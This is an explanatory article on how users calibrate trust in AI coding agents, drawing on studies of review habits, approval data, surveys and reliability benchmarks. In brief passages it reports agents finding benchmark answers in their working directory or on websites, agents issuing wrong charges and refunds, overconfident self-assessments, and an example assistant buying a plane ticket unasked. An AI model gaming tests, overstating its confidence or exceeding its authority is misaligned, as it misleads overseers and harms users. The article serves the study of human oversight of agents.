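# How users form and revise justified trust in AI agents over the life of a deployment

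## What it means to trust an agent's output, and when trust is justified

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Users have to decide how much of an agent's output to check, and revisit that decision as the agent, the work and their checking habits change. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers studied such decisions as questions of trust long before AI agents existed. Most of the data on AI agents come from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface.

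A team of programmers might give a coding agent access to its code and at first have someone read every change line by line before accepting it. After some months of mostly good changes, the team might read only those that touch payments, skim a few others and accept the rest. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a real project that has gone further. People there may review a pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) but don't have to, and over time the engineers have handed almost all reviewing to other agents.

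The team may have learned something about its agent, or it may just have got bored. Its behaviour looks the same either way.

### Trust, reliance and failure

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of decades of research on people working with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which with AI agents means acting on an agent's output, or letting the agent act, without checking everything.

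A person's trust in an agent can easily differ from how they use its output. A programmer facing a deadline may accept code she does not trust, and a colleague who trusts the agent may still read every line because company rules require it. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise software researchers for treating a high acceptance rate as trust, and note that many developers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust.

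Some philosophers would not call it trust when a user supervises an agent. They argue that monitoring rules out trust, because a person who monitors someone can be disappointed by them but not betrayed. Others doubt that a machine without consciousness can betray anybody. These are fair objections to the word, but the harm comes from what people do, such as accepting a change or letting a payment go out, so users need to get their reliance right, whatever we call the attitude behind it.

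*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives an engineering definition of trust as "accepted dependence", which doesn't require any attitude. One system trusts another to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the other's failures, even if nobody thought about the dependence or had a choice. By that definition, the team trusts its agent a little more each time the programmers remove a check, whatever they might answer in a survey.

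A failure is one output or action that does harm or does not do what the user needed. An agent can fail even when it does what the user wrote down, because the user may have needed something different. Avižienis and colleagues likewise count it as a failure when a system follows an inadequate specification. A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure with a common trigger or cause. For example, an agent that mishandles dates whenever a task spans two time zones has one failure mode, which may produce dozens of failures.

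The discussion from here relies mainly on two rates. The failure rate, *p*, is the share of tasks on which the agent fails, for a stated mix of tasks. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of failures that review, tests or monitors stop before they do harm. An escaped failure is one that no check caught in time. A clean run is a task on which nobody noticed a failure. The agent may still have failed on that task, since an escaped failure can stay in the code for months before anyone notices it.

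### Counting what gets through

The number of escaped failures to expect follows directly:

escaped failures = tasks × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Multiplying by the average cost of an escaped failure gives the expected loss.

Suppose a team's agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and fails on 0.5% of them, and careful reviewers catch 80% of the failures. A year later, the supplier has improved the agent and halved its failure rate. The reviewers, reassured, now catch 40% of the failures.

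| | Careful review | Relaxed review |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate (*p*) | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 80% | 40% |
| Failures | 50 | 25 |
| Caught | 40 | 10 |
| Escaped | 10 | 15 |

The agent became twice as good, but the number of failures that escaped review rose by half. Worse, the team sees only the number of failures it caught, which fell from 40 to 10. From its review log, the team would conclude that the agent had become four times as good, and would have reason to relax its review further.

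With *p* at 0.25%, the team would have had only 10 escapes even if its catch rate had fallen to 60%. For escapes not to rise, the share of failures that review misses, 1 − *c*, can grow only by the factor by which *p* shrinks. Teams with excellent review have the least slack, because a drop in catch rate from 99% to 98% doubles the escapes if *p* stays the same.

The numbers are invented, but the drift is plausible. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. However, *c* can't be determined from approvals alone. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

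An average cost can also hide large differences between failures. Say that of the 50 failures in the careful month, 45 are slips costing $100 each and five corrupt customer data at $20,000 each. Reviewers who catch 40 slips and none of the corruptions let through $100,500 of damage, while reviewers who catch 35 slips and all five corruptions let through $1,000. Both groups have a catch rate of 80%. Where costs differ this much, the team has to apply the formula to each failure mode separately and add up the results. Avižienis and colleagues similarly grade failures by severity and set a maximum acceptable probability for each grade. The grades range from minor failures, whose harm is of the same order as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater.

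### Why the agent alone is the wrong thing to trust

Under the formula, *p* alone is not enough to call an agent trustworthy. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and review catches 95% of those failures, one failure gets through per 2,000 tasks. That is the same rate as for an unreviewed agent that gets 99.95% of tasks right. If the team stops reviewing the first agent's work, twenty times as many failures get through, even though the agent itself has not changed.

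Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026). They write that tools that assist a person get a reliability "discount" because someone reviews the output. For agents acting alone where the stakes are high, they put the accuracy needed at between 99.9% and 99.999%, though this range is their judgement and not a measurement. Below it, they think it also matters whether an agent fails on the same things each time and whether it signals when it is unsure. This reasoning holds up, because predictable failures are easier to catch when a team knows where to look.

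The mix of tasks matters as much as the checks. Suppose the agent fails on 0.2% of routine edits and 3% of database migrations. If migrations are a tenth of its work, the overall failure rate is 0.48%. If the team, pleased with the results, raises migrations to three tenths, the rate becomes 1.04%. The team's confidence is based on a year of mostly routine edits, which is little evidence of how well the agent will do its current work. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) uses an example from the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and crash on long ones. Asking whether he trusted the program would have been a badly formed question, because the answer depended on the document.

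Trust applies to the agent together with its checks, for a stated mix of tasks and a stated severity of error. If any of these changes, the earlier judgment about whether trust is justified may no longer hold.

### Appropriate reliance and warranted trust

The word "justified" draws on two older conceptual accounts of what good trust would be, neither of which measures it for any coding agent.

Lee and See argue for appropriate reliance, which can fail in two ways. Overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Lee and See add that good trust also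 has resolution, meaning that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions at particular times rather than to the whole system. They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They also describe a loop that bears on the relaxed reviewers above, in which people may monitor automation less once they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

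Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust in terms of a contract, an explicit statement of what the user trusts the system to do, such as "never changes files outside the ones named in the task." A system is trustworthy under a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a user's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user won over by a polished interface. The user may well be right about the model, since well-funded products tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But because the trust comes from the interface, the user would trust the model just as much if it got worse and the interface stayed the same.

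To test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted, researchers can measure that trust, change the system's real ability (by weakening it, improving it, or replacing it with something that is always right), and measure the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Trust can match an agent's current ability, and so be calibrated, without being warranted, because the match may be a coincidence. Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust as equivalent to Lee and See's calibrated trust, but their own interface example suggests that the two differ. Lee and See's other two requirements remove much of the difference, since trust that has risen and fallen with an agent's ability through several real changes probably does not rest on the interface. Still, calibration only compares current trust with current ability, while warrant depends on what people would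 do if ability changed. Warrant therefore matters more for a deployment that will outlive several versions of its model. If the programmers relaxed because the agent attaches a tidy summary to each change, they would give a worse model with equally tidy summaries the same light review.

Neither idea mentions evidence directly, though evidence is all a team has when deciding whether to trust an agent. Philosophers draw a more helpful distinction. As Baltes and colleagues report, they call trust well-grounded when it matches the other party's actual trustworthiness, and justified when it rests on good evidence. Trust can be justified but not well-grounded, as when someone relies on performance reports that look honest but turn out to be forged. It can also be well-grounded but not justified, as when someone guesses the right level of trust by luck.

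Trust in an AI agent is justified when users rely on the agent no more than the evidence about its failures, their consequences and the checks on them supports. A team can meet this standard and still have a bad month, or fail it for years without suffering for it. According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists often call trust justified if nobody betrayed it, but a team deciding whether to read tomorrow's changes doesn't know the outcome yet. The standard rules out only relying too much, though relying too little also causes problems, as it did in the paper mills.

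### Who holds the evidence

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three parties. The model developer trains the model and so broadly sets what the agent can do. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around the model, including its instructions, tools and interface. The user starts the agent on a particular job and sets its goal. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let the assistant spend money.

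Each party also sees different evidence. A developer can test its model on many tasks and watch traffic from thousands of customers, but it sees less of what happens after the model responds. Anthropic reports that on its public interface it cannot reliably link separate requests into one session of work, cannot see whether a person reviews the result afterwards, and often cannot tell whether an action is real or part of a test. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions there, but treats this as an upper bound because its method sometimes found a human where there was none. With Claude Code, its own product, it can follow whole sessions. So a developer may have a fair idea of *p* on its own test tasks but very little idea of a customer's *c*, or of what an escaped failure costs that customer.

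The deploying organisation is better placed than the individual user to estimate an agent's failure rate. It knows which tasks it hands over and how the outputs are checked, and it pays for the incidents. The user knows best whether an output was what she needed, but she sees too few tasks to estimate a rate. If she gives the agent 100 tasks a month and it fails on 0.5% of them, she will encounter a failure about once every two months, and she will not notice every one.

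Real arrangements are more complicated than a split between developer, deployer and user. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) also separates out data providers, firms that serve models and firms that supply agent platforms. One company can also fill several roles. OpenAI's engineers, using their company's agent on their own code, are developer, deployer and user at once, and could in principle compare all the figures. A team that buys its agent has to ask the supplier for the failure rate and work out the catch rate itself.

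## How users' trust changes as they gain experience

Users change how closely they check an agent as they gain experience. The largest record of this comes from Claude Code. Until August 2026, it asked permission for each action by default, and users who tired of answering could turn on full auto-approval.

### From approving to interrupting

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. This share rose gradually with experience, to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

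Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. The increase suggests that experienced users were still paying attention. Anthropic interprets it as a change in how users oversee the agent. Beginners approve every step in advance, so they rarely need to stop it, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

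This is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the requirements (5%). If these shares hold for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed correcting, so the share of errors that users catch could have fallen even though interruptions nearly doubled.

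Anthropic names several other explanations for the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings push beginners towards approving each step, so part of the change may just be people changing the settings to suit themselves. Programmers can also test and compare an agent's output before releasing it, which makes the agent easier to supervise from a distance than in law or medicine.

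Selection also complicates the curves. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from their first week. Casual users appear only at the start of the curves, so some of the slope may come from a change in which users are counted.

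An agent can do some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials (12%) and seeking approval before acting (11%). These stops help users who no longer read every step, but the agent can only ask about possible problems that it identifies, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may be stopping at the wrong moments.

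Anthropic also concludes that users give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. Part of its evidence is that only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes, while METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's measures how long a human would need, not how long the model runs. METR's estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, so it doesn't justify leaving an agent unsupervised on important tasks.

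The figures for Anthropic's own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff supervised the agent less as it improved, as they should. However, the success rate depends on Claude's grading of its own work.

By the summer of 2026, many users had stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Yet users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users still push back when they can form an opinion about what the agent proposes. On 14 August, Anthropic made an automated classifier the default reviewer of actions on its individual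 and team subscriptions. Since then, a new user may see no prompts because of the default setting rather than because they trust the agent.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* followed the same people over time, which removes much of the selection problem. Habituation here means paying less attention to a check because it has rarely turned anything up. The study covers 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests over seven months of 2025, by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such requests. The reviews come from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

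| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because it averages over the extremes. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

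General leniency doesn't explain why these reviewers approved more of the agents' work, because their approval rate for human work fell over the same period. The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects for comparison. In January 2025 reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' requests and 37.8% of humans'. By June the rate for humans had dropped to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. (The July figures for human work rest on only 207 reviews.) The comparison can't show whether reviewers had grown careless about agents or the agents had improved, since either would raise approvals for agents alone. If maintainers were giving their easy jobs to agents, the work left to humans would have become harder, which would explain both the rise for agents and the fall for humans.

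The researchers offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that agents' code deserved more approvals. They may have been overloaded and eventually cleared a growing backlog by approving requests. Or they may have started approving out of habit. Workload probably plays some part, since the median wait between a request being opened and reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But that wait is time in the queue, and is little evidence of how long reviewers spent reading.

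The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved commented as much as before. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust good code would approve more of it but inspect it just as deeply.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers usually leave inline comments when they find something to say, so the number of comments depends on the code's problems as well as the reviewer's effort. If agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would approve more and comment less. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and the study has no measure of the quality of their code. The researchers acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if agents really improved.

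Some evidence suggests that reviewers approved more agent pull requests over time because the reviewers changed, not because the agents improved. The pull requests did not get smaller, so reviewers were not just seeing simpler changes. In a model of each reviewer's approvals, experience predicted approval and the calendar date hardly did. If better agents explained the rise, the date should have mattered. But reviewers gain experience as the year goes on, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers who handled several agents raised their approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, roughly nine or ten points each. That suggests the reviewers changed, or else that all three products were improving at once.

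Habituation remains a reasonable guess. The data fit it and fit rational updating nearly as well.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A person can also be careful about one kind of check and careless about another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, about half of them daily. It asked separately about reviewing the code an agent has written and approving the actions it wants to take along the way, such as deleting files or reading passwords. These actions can do harm without leaving any trace in the finished code.

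About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. These developers were not noticeably more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The 61% includes everyone who often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without a close look, so it sounds worse than it is. The share for any single kind ranged from 21% of all respondents (reading secrets and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable. Doing so is harder to justify when the action involves passwords.

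Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it elsewhere, as one would expect them to if the shift Anthropic describes were a deliberate trade. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest, and the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven kinds of action. Still, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, so some may have put their attention there instead. The survey doesn't show whether this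 monitoring catches the problems that people miss when approving actions.

It also found that the amount of autonomy developers gave depended more on the developer than on the activity, such as testing or security work. Average differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while those between activities explained 2.1%. Lee and See's standard of specificity, under which trust attaches to particular functions, would call for developers to pay more attention to the activity. Some of the remaining 70% may reflect such attention, since each developer may vary autonomy by task differently.

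These findings are all self-reported, and a survey taken at one time cannot show how habits change. Of 175 developers who explained what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 66% wanted agents to be more reliable, and 59% wanted to be able to see what agents did (35%), limit their permissions (34%) or undo their mistakes (19%).

These requests correspond to terms in the expected-loss formula. A more reliable agent has a lower *p*. Visible actions should raise *c*, while limits and an undo button reduce the loss from an uncaught failure. Many developers therefore seem to understand that trust depends on more than the agent, even if they don't always act on it. One asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log", yet only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions.

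### What developers say about trust

Heavy use of AI tools goes with qualified trust. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 73% of people who used coding assistants or agents used them daily (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). Among the roughly 14,300 people who answered a question about trust, 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 12% did not trust it for most work. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions (Stack Overflow, *Developer Survey 2026*, 2026).

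A developer can use an agent every day while trusting it this little, by giving it plenty of work that is easy to check and keeping it away from the rest. Respondents seem to do roughly this. Most AI-assisted development was in familiar code, and just 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In principle this is close to justified trust, but it depends on people doing the checking, and half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

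The survey can't show whether trust rose over the year. Stack Overflow announced that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the 87% counts every answer except general distrust, including trust for low-risk tasks only. The 2025 survey instead asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI tools. The 31% also doesn't match either of the trust figures in circulation for 2025.

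The 29% and 33% figures come from the same survey. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* gives a fall from 40% to 29% between 2024 and 2025, and Tech.co's *Survey* gives one from 43% to 33%. The first pair is three or four points lower, probably because it counts only people who "somewhat" trust the tools and leaves out the few who trust them highly. Either pair shows a drop of 10 or 11 points, but comparing a figure from one pair with a figure from the other would misstate the drop.

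Part of the drop in stated trust may come from a change in the questionnaire. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) mentions that a neutral answer added in 2025 drew some responses away. But the neutral answer should also have drawn responses away from distrust, and Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, reported that distrust rose from 31% to 46%. Over the same year, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% to 79%. Stated trust and use can therefore move in opposite directions, and a team will learn little about how much it relies on an agent by asking its members how they feel about it.

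The respondents are not a random sample either. As Our World in Data points out, frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

### Trusting the checks

In long interviews, many developers say they trust the checks around an agent more than the agent itself. Scholl, Lammert and Betz, who interviewed 26 professionals in six countries, call this "trust laundering". Developers base their trust on layers of verification, from tests of whether the code works to reviews of its overall design.

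Relying on an agent only together with its checks is reasonable, because the checks reduce the number of failures that escape, but people can trust the checks too much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Several participants said that this depends on the quality of the tests. That quality is hard to ensure because agents often write the tests too, and an agent that has misunderstood a requirement can put the same misunderstanding into the code and the test.

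The interviewees also took shortcuts such as checking the agent's plan and assuming it had followed the plan, or skimming its summary for anything odd. They tended to defer to the agent in areas they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit". He trusted the agent most where he was least able to spot a failure, which is the opposite of what the evidence would justify.

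These interviews also cast some doubt on the idea that experienced users move from approving to monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched agents at work, and most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, before the period Anthropic studied. But Anthropic's logs record when users interrupted an agent, not whether they were watching it, and a user can interrupt an agent because she happened to glance at the screen.

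Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code submitted by others than with human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, 65% reported lower initial trust and 61% said they required more evidence. If some doubt remained, 44% would block approval of AI-written work, compared with 19% for human-written work. They were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written work, and more often wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

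It is less clear whether they act on this. In the GitHub data from mid-2025, reviewers approved agents' requests more readily than humans'. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex.

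Calibrated users would also trust a system less when it gets worse. A chatbot study (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026, *CRiDiT*) offers only indirect evidence on whether users do this. It compared a running estimate of each user's trust with an estimate of how much trust the chatbot deserved. In all six cases where the software's estimates indicated too much trust and a correction followed, the gap between the two narrowed. But either estimate could have changed, so this does not show that users became warier. The study also had only 15 sessions and 144 recorded steps, and its trust score came mostly from whether people adopted the chatbot's output. Users who become less careful after good results but not more careful after bad ones will end up relying too much on any agent whose quality varies.

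### Telling learning from habituation

You can't tell from approval rates whether a reviewer has learned from experience or has stopped checking. If there are no false alarms, the share of an agent's changes that reviewers stop is the share that are faulty multiplied by the share of faulty changes they catch. For example, if 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, they stop 80 of every 1,000 changes and approve the other 92%, including 20 faulty ones.

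A year later, the team stops only 40 and approves 96%. The agent may have improved, with its failure rate *p* down to 5% and the team's catch rate *c* still at 80%, so that 10 failures escape. Or *p* may still be 10% and *c* down to 40%, so that 60 escape. The team's review log looks the same in both cases, and comments would probably have fallen in both.

If reviewers approve more of an agent's changes but still catch the same share of errors, their review is as effective as before. They may even be spending less effort on it because they have learned which parts of a change need reading. If they catch a smaller share, they are either habituated or overworked, and the effect on the team's users is much the same in both cases.

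A lower catch rate can be acceptable if the failures that now get through do little harm, or if the agent has improved by more than review has weakened. But a team can weigh these reasons only if it knows the rate has dropped.

Measuring whether reviewers get better or worse at catching failures as they gain experience requires testing them repeatedly with known failures. Singh and colleagues tested reviewers with known failures, but only once. Anthropic came closer in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen. But that decline happened within a single session, whereas approvals on GitHub rose over months.

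## Setting the starting level of trust before release

Before a team has seen a new agent do its work, it has to decide how much of that work to check. Its evidence comes from tests, and the main result reported is usually accuracy, the share of benchmark tasks that the agent completed. Accuracy estimates 1 − *p* for the benchmark's task mix. It doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task, or whether anything would warn a user that an output is wrong. It also may not reflect how the agent will behave after testing.

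### Running the same task more than once

An agent that succeeds at a task once can fail when it tries the same task again. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in the test. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%, if every run has an independent 10% chance of failing. If the agent instead always fails on the same tenth of tasks and never on the others, pass^8 is 90%.

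These patterns call for different precautions. When the agent always fails at the same tasks, a team can find those tasks and keep them away from it. When failures are independent, the team can't pick out safe tasks, and one successful demonstration proves little, but the team can run a task twice and compare the results. That comparison would not help with an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

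To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*ₛ. They then calculate the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain only successes, C(*c*ₛ, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and average this share over the tasks. If an agent succeeds on four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the task's pass^2 estimate is 0.6.

Real agents fall between the two patterns. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer. One built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% on all ten, so its results varied between attempts on roughly two tasks in five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70% of single runs, and its rate of success on all three of three runs was 61%. If its failures had been independent, the second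 figure would have been 35%, so it mostly failed on the same tasks each time.

Some of the inconsistency came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. They worked from the benchmark's grading scripts, which users don't have, though users usually know what they want. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%. Removing the randomness in how a model picks its words helped two smaller models and hurt a third, so a team can't rely on that setting to make its agent consistent.

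### Reliability beyond accuracy

Pass^k treats all failures alike and covers only the exact tasks in the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a broader set of measures from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
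|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success rates, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
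| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service jobs from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline jobs because those contained errors. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

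Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on the customer-service jobs and barely on the general problems. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. The newest models broke rules less often, and wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

The comparison between reliability and accuracy depends partly on how the overall reliability score is calculated. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the overall score is an average that includes robustness, and nearly every agent already scores above 0.84 on robustness, which leaves the average little room to rise. Agents also gain points for failing consistently. Outcome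 consistency for a task is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than an agent that gets 71% of tasks right. A team will learn more from the separate metrics than from the overall score.

In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no results for current models. These three were more accurate than their predecessors but not much more reliable, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable. The group also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test. A file in the agents' working directory contained the answers, other file names revealed which benchmark it was, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted copies. The group has closed these routes,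 but other public benchmarks may have similar ones, and an agent that looks up the answers will seem more accurate than it is.

### When an agent's stated confidence helps

A user can't tell from an agent's average accuracy whether to check a particular output. Asking the agent for its confidence as a percentage might help, provided the percentage reflects how likely the output is to be correct.

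Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. When a calibrated agent states 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

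For deciding which outputs to review, an agent's discrimination (how well its confidence scores separate successes from failures) matters more than its calibration. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user choose which outputs to check. If an agent states 99% for every success and 95% for every failure, its scores are badly calibrated, but the user can find every failure by checking the outputs marked 95%. A team can correct poor calibration afterwards by looking up how often outputs at each confidence level succeeded.

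Coding agents have done badly on both calibration and discrimination. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had a fresh copy of each model review the proposed changes and estimate the chance that they were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the changes were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% with 22% correct, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% with 27% correct. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct changes from incorrect ones, was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than chance. The models did slightly better when they estimated their chances before seeing any solution, perhaps because seeing a plausible change makes them more confident, though with 100 tasks the difference could be luck.

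Relying on agreement between models was no safer. Before seeing a solution, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic, at about twice the cost per review. For GPT, this lowered every estimate by about the same amount, which a team could do itself by subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell further on faulty changes than on correct ones, although this too could be chance. None of the reviewing copies could run code, so an agent that can run good tests may judge its work better.

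Confidence is more informative in some other kinds of work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied five models on long research tasks, mostly web searches for obscure facts. Discrimination averaged 0.85 when the agents had finished but no more than 0.60 halfway through. The agents often changed their line of search, so their confidence at the midpoint was about an approach they later dropped. A user would do better to let such an agent finish, and restart it if its final confidence is low, than to interrupt it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that act in physical or simulated surroundings. The models were generally overconfident, but their discrimination ranged from 0.53 to 0.93.

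| Task | Discrimination (AUROC) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes, after the work | 0.51–0.58 | Kaddour and colleagues |
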